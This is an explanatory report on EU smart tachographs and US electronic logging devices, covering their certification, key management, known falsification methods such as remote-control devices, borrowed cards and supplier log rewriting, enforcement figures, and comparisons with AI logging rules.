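When the truck crosses from Poland into Germany, and later into the Netherlands, version 2 records each crossing automatically. It saves both countries, the position, the time, the odometer reading and the authentication flag to both the unit and the card. With earlier devices, the driver had to enter the new country by hand at the first possible stop. The driver still has to enter that loading is taking place, and the unit then adds the position and time.

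### The message to the roadside

An officer on a bridge can point a reader at a moving truck and receive data from its tachograph by short-range radio. The tachograph transmits only when an officer's equipment requests it, and the officer needs an official card to decode the data.

A version 1 device sends 19 items, and version 2 adds six more. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants list them all, including:

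- whether the unit has recorded a motion conflict, meaning that the sensor and the satellites disagreed
- any fault in the motion sensor
- the time of the latest "security breach attempt"
- the number of power interruptions in the last ten days
- the dates of the last two calibrations
- whether a valid driver card is in the slot
- the truck's current speed

The six newer items are the time of the latest authenticated position and five totals of driving time, such as the hours driven this week. If the truck passes at 80 km/h with no valid driver card, the officer has good reason to stop it.

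The message only selects vehicles for inspection. Under Article 9 of Regulation 165/2014, it can never lead to an automatic fine. A motion conflict may come from manipulation or a worn-out sensor, and a power interruption may come from an ordinary repair. The officer has to stop the truck, read the full data and examine the equipment. The authorities must delete the message within three hours unless it points to possible manipulation, and must also delete it if the inspection finds none.

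A manipulation that triggers no event does not show up in the radio message. Random checks therefore remain important, and Article 9 expressly allows officers to carry them out. Coverage also depends on how many devices officers have for reading the message. Countries had until August 2024 to provide these "to an appropriate extent", which leaves each government to decide how many to buy.

When an officer inspecting the truck puts an official card into the unit, the unit records the check. An officer who breaks a seal must write down the old and new seal numbers, the date and time, and the number of the official card. If a seal is found missing in Rotterdam, the driver can use this written record to show whether an officer near Hanover removed it.

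### Who approves the device and holds the keys

A tachograph manufacturer must obtain type approval from an authority in one EU country, which requires three certificates. A recognised certification body tests security, the type-approval authority tests functions, and a single laboratory under the European Commission tests whether the device works with every other approved unit and card. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) specifies that the security certificate uses the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products.

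The approval covers one exact design. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to hardware or software before making it, and the authority can demand new certificates. If tachograph law applied to chatbots, OpenAI would have had to notify an authority before updating GPT-4o in April 2025.

Manufacturers must look for weaknesses throughout a product's life, but the certification body only has to confirm that "individuals in possession of publicly available knowledge" cannot exploit the known ones. That test doesn't cover a well-funded gang with an unpublished method. A vehicle unit can also stay in service for 15 years, during which attackers' tools improve. If certifiers refuse new equipment because the prescribed security has become obsolete, authorities may keep approving that equipment as long as no lawful alternative exists. The Commission then has a year to begin a procedure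 for restoring security.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre keeps a European root key and uses it to certify a key for each national authority. The national authorities then certify the keys in cards and vehicle units. When the driver in Poznań inserts the card, the card and the unit check each other's certificates back to the root key. An inspector's software can do the same with a downloaded file, so the haulier cannot pass off a false record signed with a key it made up.

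The key for pairing a motion sensor is split between the vehicle unit and the workshop's card, so a haulier without a workshop card cannot pair a new sensor.

Four types of card separate what people can do with the device:

- A driver card identifies one person and stores that person's activities. It is valid for up to five years.
- A company card lets a haulier view, print and download its own data, and lock them so that other companies cannot.
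- A control card lets an officer read and download the data and check the calibration at the roadside.
- A workshop card activates and calibrates the tachograph. It expires within a year, has a PIN, and stores at least 88 calibrations with the old and new values.

Hauliers therefore have access to their records but cannot recalibrate the device that makes them. If someone resets the number of pulses per kilometre, the change is recorded on the workshop's card, and the unit records which workshop made it.

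### Workshops and inspections

Only government-approved workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. They fit the seals, each with a unique number. The numbers appear on a plaque in the cab and in the unit's memory, so replacing a broken seal with a similar one would leave a mismatch. If a mechanic has to break a seal to reach the gearbox, a written statement with the time and reason must stay in the truck, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

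A workshop inspects the whole installation at least every two years. It checks the seals against the plaque, measures the tyres, looks for manipulation devices, recalibrates the unit and fits new seals. If the memory shows a suspicious event since the last visit, the workshop also checks that the sensor on the gearbox is the one originally paired with the unit. The workshop must also inspect the installation after a repair or a change of registration number, or if the clock is wrong by more than 20 minutes.

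The workshop is probably the weakest part of this arrangement, because the haulier chooses and pays it. The EU has tried to limit this conflict of interest. A business that qualifies for a company card should not receive a workshop card unless authorities allow an exception, so a haulier usually cannot calibrate its own fleet. Governments must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years, but they may do so without a visit. Unannounced technical audits have to cover only 10% of workshops a year. If a country audited only that minimum, chosen at random each year, a workshop would have a 59% chance of going five years without an unannounced audit.

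In principle, nobody in the tachograph system can produce a convincing false record alone. The manufacturer needs approval for its design, the haulier cannot certify a key, the workshop cannot hide its calibrations from an auditor, and the driver cannot edit the truck's memory. The Commission has a lot of control for one institution, since it writes the technical rules, oversees a laboratory and runs the root key, but it gains nothing when a driver works an extra hour. The AI Act's logging articles do not require this separation of roles.

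The separation is much less effective if the parties work together. A haulier and a driver often want the same false record, and a workshop that joins them supplies the card they lack.

### What it costs operators

A haulier has to buy the tachograph, pay an approved workshop to install it, and take the truck off the road for each workshop visit. Inspections are due every two years, so a unit that lasts its full 15 years needs at least seven, plus any repair visits. The haulier must also train drivers, check regularly that they use the device correctly, and avoid pay schemes that encourage misuse. It is liable for its drivers' infringements, although a country may limit this to cases where the haulier itself breached certain duties.

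The replacement deadlines made this more expensive. A truck registered in June 2019 came with a version 1 device, which had to be replaced by August 2025, after about six years, if the truck worked abroad. The earlier deadline, for trucks with older devices, caused enough difficulty that governments relaxed it. The European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025) records that member states agreed on a two-month "educational learning period" on December 18, 2024, less than two weeks before the requirement took effect.

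For a small van firm, most of these duties are new. Trans.info's *Tachograph for vans* notes that vans already in use need the device too, and that only a certified workshop may install and calibrate it. *Smart Tachograph 2 (LCVs)*, from Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA), says drivers also need cards and must record their breaks and other work, and warns of fines for driving without the device. *Третина перевізників ризикує отримати штрафи через нові правила ЄС* (2026), from the Ukrainian motoring site Auto24, reported that about a third of the affected vans were not ready when the rule took effect in July 2026.

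Participants at the Commission's forum in early 2026 discussed over-the-air software updates and remote downloads, according to Eurowag. Remote updates would save hauliers a trip to the workshop, and security fixes could reach trucks within days. But they would also let a manufacturer change the software in thousands of trucks without a licensed mechanic checking any of them, so the approval of each update would matter even more.

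## How have tachographs been falsified, and how is it found out?

Drivers and hauliers have falsified tachograph records mainly by hiding the truck's movement, driving on another person's card, or changing the calibration. Officers usually notice because the record does not match evidence outside it, such as the distance the truck covered or the person at the wheel.

Cases of suspected tachograph tampering still turn up regularly. On November 3, 2026, Austrian police stopped a truck driver on suspicion of manipulating driving and rest records. They counted 34 infringements and took a deposit of several thousand euros, according to Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026). Three weeks later, The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reported two arrests in Spain after a roadside inspection.

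### A truck that drove 634 kilometres and recorded 301

In August 2026, French gendarmes checked a truck in Saint-Jean-d'Angély. Its tachograph had recorded 301 kilometres, but the officers found that it had travelled 634. The driver eventually handed over a remote control and admitted using it to conceal driving time, according to trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*. At 80 km/h, the missing 333 kilometres would take just over four hours, nearly half the normal daily driving limit. The driver also failed to produce the Community licence required for international haulage, and the authorities demanded a deposit of €3,750.

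The movement signal in this record was false. The truck's memory and the driver's card both depend on it, so comparing them would probably have revealed nothing. The officers needed a distance that the remote control had not affected, but the article does not give their source for it.

Inspectors can also find the device used to falsify the records. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes joint checks in November 2025 in which technical experts from BALM, a German agency that inspects trucks, discovered a complex manipulation device on a tachograph. They banned the vehicle from the road until it was legal again and a deposit of €30,000, the expected fine, had been paid.

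Police sometimes find falsified tachographs by investigating the supplier first. In 2020, Belgian investigators, working with colleagues in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland, stopped a criminal group based in Poland. The police then found thousands of manipulated trucks, with several in every EU country, according to police expert Frederic Martin, interviewed in Pluton Logistics' *Driving with Another Driver’s Card Remains a Very “Popular” Offense*. Drivers and companies received heavy fines and had to install new, legal tachographs.

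### Driving on someone else's card

A driver who has used up the day's hours can keep driving by using the card of someone who has been resting. In October 2026, inspectors in The Hague caught a truck driver using another person's card, according to Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026). The driver could not show any record of driving and rest times and lacked the required professional qualification. The fines could total €14,000 or more.

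When a driver uses a borrowed card, everything in the record except the driver's name can be genuine. Unless officers catch the driver in the cab, they need evidence that the card's owner was somewhere else.

When someone drives on a borrowed card, the card and the vehicle unit both record the same wrong person. An expert quoted in the British trade magazine Commercial Motor in 2008, when digital tachographs were still fairly new, was therefore too optimistic in expecting most people who borrowed cards to be caught eventually because inspectors had "two sources of information". The two records are more useful against someone who drives without a card, because an approved unit records the trip and the driver's own card has a gap. In November 2026, Danish police fined a driver 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) for sixteen trips without a card in a truck that also had an illegal tachograph, according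 to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

### False calibration

A wrongly calibrated tachograph records the wrong speed and distance. In 1998, the British government hired the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson to look for weaknesses in the planned digital tachograph. He reported in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that corrupt fitters often set existing tachographs to show about 90% of the true speed. A truck doing 100 km/h would then appear to be doing 90, and a 500-kilometre trip would appear as 450. The recorded driving hours would still be right, so this fraud mainly helps people who want to speed.

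Inspectors could catch a false setting by comparing the setting inside the instrument with the one on its plate. If the two differed and the seal was intact, they could prove the error was intentional.

Committing this kind of fraud with a digital tachograph requires a workshop card, and British mechanics must pass a criminal-records check to get one. However, Anderson wrote in 2020 that the owners of crooked workshops set up new firms. A proposal for unannounced audits and conflict-of-interest rules met some resistance in 2011. Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters* quotes a British freight association's concern that hauliers who calibrated their own trucks would lose control of the work.

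### What Anderson expected in 1998

Anderson's report drew on a survey of 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators. All the convictions involved the older analogue devices.

| What the offender did | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Abused procedures without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Tampered with the signal, power supply, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
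| Tampered with the instrument, mostly its calibration | 5% | 7% |
| Used a radio-controlled device or similar | Under 1% | Under 1% |

One common abuse of procedures was "ghosting", in which correctly working tachographs produced charts that suggested a company had more drivers than it did. The trip from Dundee to Southampton is about 800 kilometres and takes around ten hours. A company running one truck a day in each direction should have had four drivers, but some used only two.

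The survey counted convictions, so it understates tampering that was hard to detect. Only six convictions were for radio-controlled devices, although police intelligence suggested that these were spreading. Officers who stopped a speeding truck but couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the defence could cite a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph that contradicted the officers' radar.

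Tampering was mostly discovered because the recorded journeys were impossible. One chart showed 600 kilometres for a drive from Dundee to Southampton, which is longer than that. French gendarmes caught a driver in much the same way 28 years later.

Anderson predicted that digital tachographs would do little about ghosting while old and new trucks shared the roads, and that inspectors would lose the detail that paper charts gave them. He also expected criminals to forge cards in bulk, because many cards in the draft design shared the same secrets. He recommended public-key cryptography, which can give each card its own secret key, and the EU later adopted it.

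In later editions of a textbook, Anderson found that most of the predicted problems had appeared. Companies could split a driver's hours between an old truck with a chart and a new one with a card. Many drivers had more than one card, either borrowed from friends or issued by a second country. Since 2018, EU countries have had to share data through a common register to catch duplicates, but a missing middle name can prevent a match. The card fraud Anderson describes in 2020 mostly involves genuine cards, so the worst prediction, about forgery, seems not to have come true.

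Digital tachographs encrypt the signal that the gearbox sensor sends to the cab, so cheats began to falsify the movement that the sensor measured. The false data reached the cab correctly encrypted. In 2009 the EU explicitly banned devices that alter data before encryption, and it required an extra motion sensor in vehicles registered from 2012.

Digital signatures also caused problems in court. Judges saw them as strings of characters on small printouts, and there was no approved equipment to check them. The police went back to ordinary evidence procedures. They copied the haulier's disk, sealed the copies in bags, gave one copy to the defence and kept a paper log of who had done what.

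Anderson concluded in 2020 that going digital "wasn't an improvement". Nobody had collected comparable fraud statistics for analogue and digital tachographs, so this was a judgement. Anderson relied on officials' view that unrealistic journeys were about as easy to spot as before, but that the devices used to fake them had become harder to find. The judgement mostly concerns the digital tachographs of 2006, because smart tachographs had been compulsory in new trucks for only about a year.

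Anderson thought that better enforcement would have achieved more than better technology. British officials check a sample of recorded journeys against data from the national network of number-plate cameras, and investigate a company more closely if the two don't match. Dutch inspectors prefer to visit hauliers and check delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. Until March 2018, British officers who found past offences in a foreign driver's records had to send the case to court, and the driver often failed to appear. A change in the law then let them fine such drivers on the spot, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

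### How common is manipulation?

Official figures are a poor guide to how many drivers cheat. They include only what officers found, often in vehicles they had picked because something looked wrong.

*Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* reports results from the control weeks run by ROADPOL, the European network of traffic police. Officers found 796 manipulated tachographs among 329,429 trucks and buses in February 2021, or one in 414. In October 2020, they had found 321 among 206,304 trucks, or one in 643. ROADPOL called this a clear rise but did not explain how officers had chosen the vehicles. A different mix of countries or more thorough searches could produce the same change.

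The February 2021 count also included 4,255 tachographs that drivers had not used properly, which bring the share to about 1.5%. In the same week of 2026, Spanish officers imposed 257 sanctions for misuse or manipulation in 26,189 inspections, about 1%, according to *Spain’s Truck-and-Bus Checks Cite 5,706 Drivers After 26,189 Inspections* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives the broadest figures, which cover 2021 and 2022. National authorities found about 3.03 million offences against the rules on driving time and tachographs. Offences involving the recording equipment made up 12% of them, or roughly 360,000, compared with 9% of 2.25 million in the previous two years. This category combines malfunction, misuse and manipulation, so it includes honest drivers with faulty units.

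EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, and they checked 4.7% on average. Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days at company premises and 2.11 at the roadside. The Commission concludes that company visits are more efficient. An inspector in an office can compare months of records, but the higher rate may also be partly because authorities visit companies they already distrust.

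The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describe two ways to choose vehicles for inspection. Officers can use the haulier's risk rating, which reflects past offences, or the radio message that a smart tachograph sends to the roadside. In the joint checks of November 2025, inspectors used this message to select trucks. Some teams examined only trucks from countries whose inspectors were present, so that they could check national databases on the spot. Inspectors found 376 infringements in 368 vehicles. Selecting trucks this way is a sensible use of officers' time, but it makes the results useless for estimating how many trucks on the road have a false record.

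The best available estimate of how many drivers cheat may still be the one in Anderson's 1998 report. Well-informed people in Britain then thought that 5–10% of drivers offended persistently and that about half offended occasionally. This estimate was an opinion about one country and covered every kind of tachograph fraud.

It is too early to tell whether the newest devices have reduced cheating. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission argued before 2019 that a rise in manipulation offences made the smart tachograph urgent. The figures for 2021 and 2022 came after the smart tachograph was introduced, but many trucks still had older equipment, and version 2 did not yet exist. ROADPOL now teaches officers to detect manipulation of both smart versions, which suggests cheats have adapted to them.

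A second source of evidence helps expose falsification only if someone has time to compare it with the first. ROADPOL's courses on digital tachographs teach officers to find contradictions in documents and printouts, and to take measurements on sensors and vehicle units. But between the Commission's last two reporting periods, the number of officers trained to analyse digital records fell by 15%, from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices they had for doing so fell by 36%.

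### Security flaws in approved devices

In 1998 a British minister told Parliament that experts familiar with the latest tampering techniques would have to test digital tachographs before they were approved (Hansard, 1998). Even so, two approved version 2 models needed compulsory security updates in 2026.

The legal basis is Article 20(4) of Regulation 165/2014. Under it, national approval authorities inform the Commission when someone must fix a vulnerability in a vehicle unit, motion sensor or card. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists the affected equipment:

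| Model | Vulnerable software | Update compulsory from |
|---|---|---|
| Continental DTCO 1381 4.1 | 04.01.26 | July 15, 2026 |
| Stoneridge SE5000-8.1, revisions B to E | 1214 and 1619 | September 1, 2026 |

The list does not describe the flaws or report that anyone has exploited them. Workshops must install the update by the next periodic inspection, or when they first fit the unit. Inspections can be two years apart, so a Continental unit that passed inspection in early July 2026 could lawfully run the vulnerable software until July 2028.

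Each corrected version has its own approval number, so a court judging a record from one of these tachographs can establish which software made the record and whether that version had a known flaw.

Stoneridge covers the cost of the security updates itself, while Continental, whose tachograph business now operates as Aumovio, requires a paid voucher, according to trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*. The haulage body IRU objects that its members bought approved devices and should not pay for flaws found later. In trans.info's *Tachograph security updates*, IRU argues that phone makers normally pay for such repairs and that Stoneridge's decision shows the charge is a commercial choice.

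The Polish haulage association TLP has demanded free updates, refunds and payment for the extra workshop labour. It has given members a form for documenting charges and says it has prepared further legal steps. Charging for the update also gives hauliers a reason to wait until the last permitted day, which leaves vulnerable devices on the road for longer.

### Tougher criminal penalties

Several countries now treat tachograph tampering as a crime that can lead to prison. These are the maximum sentences that trans.info lists:

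| Country | Maximum sentence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 year, and a €30,000 fine | Falsifying data or altering the equipment |
| Sweden | 1 year | Tampering, or dealing in equipment for it |
| Spain | 3 years | Falsifying a document |
| Poland | 5 years | Interfering with the odometer |
| Italy | 5 years | Disabling equipment that protects workers |

Only the French and Swedish provisions specifically cover monitoring equipment. In the other three countries, prosecutors must prosecute tampering under a broader offence. Spain's Supreme Court supported this approach in 2020 in a case about a tachograph that recorded rest while the truck was moving. A Spanish employer who took part in such a scheme, or pressured the driver, may also be liable.

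France has a separate penalty of up to six months in prison for drivers who use someone else's card. Czech authorities can demand a deposit of up to 200,000 korunas if they fear that a foreign or unreliable haulier will avoid paying.

Sweden's law, *Lag om åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), took effect on August 1, 2026. It makes it a crime to falsify, block or delete tachograph data, and a separate crime to use a vehicle with equipment that can do so. The second offence should make prosecution easier, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the data for a particular journey was false. The same maximum sentence applies to anyone who makes, develops, possesses, distributes, sells or offers for sale products designed for tampering. A group like the one in Poland could therefore face charges in Sweden without evidence about any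 individual truck.

The law also gives officers new powers to search. The government had originally proposed letting both police officers and civilian vehicle inspectors search a truck if they suspected serious misuse of a driver card. Sweden's Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), a group of senior judges who review bills, advised against this in *Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* in March 2026. The judges noted that the government had given no figures on how common manipulation was or whether it was increasing, so they could not weigh the public interest against drivers' constitutional protection from searches. They added that lower courts had already convicted drivers of forgery or misuse of documents for using other people's cards, and that police could search for evidence of those crimes under existing law.

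The narrower final version lets only a police officer search a truck and its driver for another person's card. A vehicle inspector may search the truck for tampering equipment if the tachograph appears manipulated and waiting would risk losing the evidence. Whoever carries out a search must report it to the police immediately and write down who ordered it, on what grounds, who took part and what they removed.

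According to trans.info, Swedish police will also send information from every roadside check to the transport agency, which uses it in hauliers' risk ratings. If the agency publishes how many checks found nothing wrong and how officers chose the trucks, Sweden could begin to produce the figures the judges asked for.

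## Why have electronic logs in US trucks been easy to falsify?

Some companies that supply electronic logging devices (ELDs) can rewrite the hours the devices have recorded, and for years the US regulator listed devices without testing them. Former drivers at one Illinois trucking company have sworn that they could get extra hours by sending a message. A European driver, by contrast, usually has to interfere with a sensor or borrow a card to create a false record.

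US truck drivers may normally drive for up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty, and only within 14 hours of starting work. Most long-distance drivers must also stop driving once they have been on duty for 70 hours in eight days. Taking 34 hours off in a row resets that count.

Most drivers used to record these hours on paper. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, required them to switch to ELDs by December 18, 2017. Companies that already had an older type of electronic recorder could keep using it for two more years. In its final rule, FMCSA (2015) estimated that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. Trucks from before model year 2000 are exempt, as are drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30.

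### What the 2015 rule requires

An ELD connects to the engine control module, the computer that runs the engine, and reads whether the engine is on, whether the truck is moving, how many miles the truck has covered and how many hours the engine has run. Once the truck passes a set speed of at most 5 mph, the ELD must treat it as moving until it has stood still for three seconds. After five minutes without movement, the ELD prompts the driver to choose what to record. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, the ELD switches to "on duty, not driving".

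The device makes an entry when the engine starts or stops, when the driver changes status, and at least once an hour on the road. An entry normally gives the date, time, location, mileage and engine hours, and identifies the driver, truck and company. To protect drivers' privacy, the location is accurate only to about a mile, or to about ten miles on authorised personal trips. The clock may be wrong by up to ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for the newest tachographs.

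In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down FMCSA's previous rule on electronic recorders because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use them to harass drivers. The 2015 rule therefore lets a company's correction to a log take effect only if the driver confirms it. Drivers can also propose corrections, and both must give a reason. Nobody may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically, and the original entry must be kept after every edit. For example, a driver who forgets to log an hour's lunch as off duty can correct the entry that evening, and the original remains on file.

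These safeguards protect a driver from a dishonest employer. They do little when both want the same false record, and they depend on the supplier's software for enforcement. Under the rule, an ELD must not let anyone alter or erase the original data. But the ELD includes the central computer system that stores the records, which the supplier may run. An AI provider that holds the only log of its own model has similar power over the evidence.

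At a roadside check, the driver sends the records to the inspector electronically. An ELD must support either both web transfer and email or both Bluetooth and USB, with a screen or printout as a backup. Every ELD must produce data in the same standard format, so inspectors don't need to learn a new one for each brand.

While FMCSA was drafting the rule, the ELD supplier BigRoad objected that a secret key for these transfers would have to be stored on every device, where someone might extract it. Even a well-guarded key offers limited protection against falsification, because the supplier obtains it and could alter a file before signing.

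Companies must also keep up to eight supporting documents for each day a driver works, such as delivery papers, fuel receipts, dispatch messages and payroll records. They must keep them for six months, the same minimum that the EU AI Act sets for logs. These documents are the main outside check on the ELD, but the trucking company holds them. Drivers don't have to carry the documents, though they must show an inspector any that are in the truck.

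### Warnings before the rule took effect

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, argued in its comments that ELDs would hardly improve on paper logs. An ELD can detect that a truck is parked, but the driver has to enter whether the time was rest or work. OOIDA submitted invented logs to show how false entries could hide up to 11 hours of unlawful driving a day.

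FMCSA replied with two cases of falsified paper logs. In one, toll receipts showed that a driver was at least 500 miles from the logged location. In the other, the log for a delivery trip from Arkansas to California showed 30 hours of driving with the required ten-hour breaks, but satellite tracking showed 34 hours and no stop longer than three hours. The agency said an ELD would have exposed both drivers immediately.

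FMCSA was probably right about those drivers, who could falsify their logs only by hand. It was too optimistic about what would happen once technicians did the falsifying. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had warned in its comments that the proposal might still let drivers or companies manipulate the data on its way to inspectors.

### A supplier's word

To get an ELD onto FMCSA's list, the supplier registers on the agency's website and certifies that the product meets the technical requirements. Trucking companies may use only listed devices. FMCSA published test procedures, but suppliers can use other tests if they describe them. The agency would run its own tests only if it decided to evaluate a device already on the list.

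The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which represents truck inspectors in North America, had asked FMCSA to make its tests compulsory, as had FedEx and a bus operators' association. CVSA also wanted certification to cover resistance to tampering. FMCSA kept the tests voluntary and instead added a procedure for removing faulty devices from the list after giving the supplier a chance to fix them. It told commenters that each supplier was responsible for its own product's compliance.

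An FMCSA official later gave a more practical reason, saying on background that the agency did not have the money or staff to field-test every device, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA standing up vetting process for ELD certifications*. That explains why FMCSA did not test the devices itself, but it could still have required suppliers to pay for independent tests, as EU law requires outside certificates before a tachograph can receive type approval.

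Suppliers disagreed about how demanding registration was. An executive at Omnitracs, an established supplier, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that "it's a registration process; it's not a certification process". Another supplier, Gorilla Safety, said that FMCSA asked for extra details and documents and did not simply trust applicants. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* points out that suppliers certify their devices under penalty of perjury. However, a supplier that certifies a device falsely is at risk only if somebody tests it.

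The Ohio Trucking Association warned in 2014 that an honest company might have to replace the equipment in its whole fleet if FMCSA listed a device and later found that it broke the rules. Many companies had to do this in 2026.

### Invented drivers and rewritten hours

An ELD can record every mile correctly but assign the driving to the wrong person. Long-distance trucks sometimes carry two drivers, who take turns driving and resting. CVSA has published an example of an ELD log that listed a co-driver who did not exist, so one person's driving appeared to be split legally between two. In another CVSA example, reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, a company created a second account for a real driver with slightly different details. The driver switched between the two accounts and kept driving past the legal limit.

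This is the US equivalent of driving on another person's tachograph card, except that drivers get their accounts from the trucking company instead of a national authority. The 2015 rule requires a driver's licence number for each account, but the company enters the number.

Rewriting the record itself is harder to detect. Since July 2025, Overdrive has reported on suppliers of listed ELDs that phone truckers and offer to edit their logs. Inspectors can see when a log has been honestly edited. Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA's annual Roadcheck blitz* reports that, according to CVSA, some manipulated records show no sign of a change and look like the logs of a driver who has obeyed the rules perfectly.

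In autumn 2026, truck driver Francis Buchanan showed Derek Barrs, the head of FMCSA, how an ELD provider could reset the driver's record. Garner-Bunch (2026) published a picture of the demonstration, which took place in a parked truck, in *Cracking down on fraud* on November 13. The demonstration shows that the weakness still existed nearly nine years after ELDs became compulsory, though it cannot show how many providers offer this service.

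### Two companies and their answers

The most detailed allegations concern Extra Mile International (EMI), a 207-truck company in Orland Park, Illinois. Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network* (2026) describes sworn declarations by about half a dozen former drivers in a case in the Circuit Court of Cook County. The drivers allege that EMI used a group chat on Telegram, where people who called themselves its "Log Department" changed drivers' hours. One driver wrote that the staff offered to reset the 70-hour count without the 34 hours off. The declarations include screenshots of conversations.

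EMI's representative told Overdrive that drivers are sometimes unhappy when they leave, and that they make claims with "no actual proof". The representative did not work at EMI at the time and knew nothing about its use of the ELD, which Phoenix ELD supplied. Phoenix did not respond to Overdrive before the article appeared. The article reports no court ruling on whether the allegations are true.

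On May 29, 2025, the court ordered EMI and Phoenix to preserve all records of drivers' hours and the Telegram discussions about them. EMI's lawyers replied that EMI could not comply, because Phoenix alone owned and controlled the platform. In August they said that the Telegram communications had been outsourced to a company in Serbia. A few weeks later, EMI's managing partner testified to being the sole owner of that company but denied any involvement in running it.

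The drivers' lawyer also asked about Log365, a firm under the same ownership as Phoenix that had never registered as an ELD supplier. The managing partner did not know whether Log365 had been able to change EMI's logs and could not remember whether it had ever charged EMI. When Overdrive published its report in March 2026, EMI faced a contempt hearing in April for failing to produce records.

The dispute over the records is a serious problem even if the drivers' allegations are false. A court wanted to know how long EMI's drivers had worked, and EMI said another company controlled the evidence. The EU AI Act splits logs between provider and deployer, which could lead to the same argument.

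A former driver alleged similar cheating at Prime Route Transport, which has 75 trucks. Overdrive published a video that, according to the driver, shows a company representative manipulating an ELD. Overdrive's *Prime Route responds to ELD cheating allegations* (2026) reports that the company denies "any wrongdoing" and disputes conclusions based on "incomplete or unverified information". The company said it is committed to following the regulations but did not address the ELD allegation in detail.

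Overdrive had also found that 33 of Prime Route's trucks appeared in inspection records under another carrier, Trytime Transport, which lost its operating authority in March 2026. Prime Route said such overlaps are common when companies lease trucks or move equipment between affiliates. Leasing does explain many overlaps, but it also means an inspector who looks up only one company's history may miss part of a truck's past.

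### How inspectors catch a perfect log

Until 2026, inspectors had no separate violation code for ELD tampering. A driver who wrongly marked a work trip as personal use could receive the same false-log violation as one whose supplier had invented a whole day of rest. Inspectors began using a new code for tampering on April 1, 2026, and a driver they catch must stop for ten hours. Transport Topics reports that CVSA issued a bulletin to help inspectors recognise tampering and apply the new rule.

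Between April 1 and May 17, Oregon put 283 drivers out of service for falsifying electronic logs, about six a day, according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*. The state's transport department said it had focused on the problem for more than two years and found it at a wide variety of companies. It refused to describe its techniques because cheats would read about them too.

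By May 19, Arizona's inspectors had recorded about 281 violations in roughly 115 inspections, according to Overdrive's *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*. Arizona counts each falsified day separately, so an average inspection uncovered two or three false days. Oregon's 283 is the number of drivers, so the two states' figures can't be meaningfully added together.

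Arizona's officers compare the ELD record with all supporting documents and the driver's account. They also look for signs of exhaustion, such as bloodshot eyes, which cast doubt on a log that shows ten hours of sleep. Inspectors in New Hampshire told Overdrive that they were "behind the curve", so a state with few recorded cases of falsification may simply have less practice at finding them.

The ten-hour stop is a mild punishment, because it is as long as the break the driver should have taken anyway. Overdrive notes that drivers get the same stop for a completely invented log as for many ordinary violations. The driver's employer risks more, since FMCSA can impose civil penalties and, under the 2015 rule, tampering with an ELD counts as an acute violation in a company's safety rating. However, someone has to trace the false log to the company first, and the driver may have good reasons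 to keep quiet.

### Removing devices from the list

Oregon's inspectors report suspect ELDs to FMCSA, which investigates and can remove the devices from its list. FMCSA removed 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) reports another 27 removals in the first months of 2026. A further 12 on May 20 brought the total since January 2025 to 79, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*. FMCSA removed ten more in July, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes 10 ELDs and gives carriers 60 days to replace devices* (2026).

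In November 2026, FMCSA removed more electronic logging devices from its registered list at once than ever before. FMCSA's announcement and Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, give the number as 133, while FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives 121. By either count, the agency has removed more than 200 devices since the start of 2025.

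A device's removal from the list does not prove that anyone used it to cheat. FleetOwner says the devices removed in November failed federal registration requirements, which can mean a technical fault or missing information. After the May removals, the head of First ELD, one of the suppliers, said the company was working with FMCSA to correct the problems and get back on the list. FMCSA restores a device once the supplier has fixed every deficiency.

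Trucking companies have 60 days to replace a removed ELD. Until then, their drivers have to go back to paper logs or logging software, and after the deadline inspectors can order them off the road. A company that chose its ELD in good faith from a government list has to pay for a replacement and retrain its drivers. OOIDA and the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, still supported the November action, according to *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026). OOIDA had fought earlier rules on electronic recorders in court, so its support suggests that the cheating worries small operators as well as large ones.

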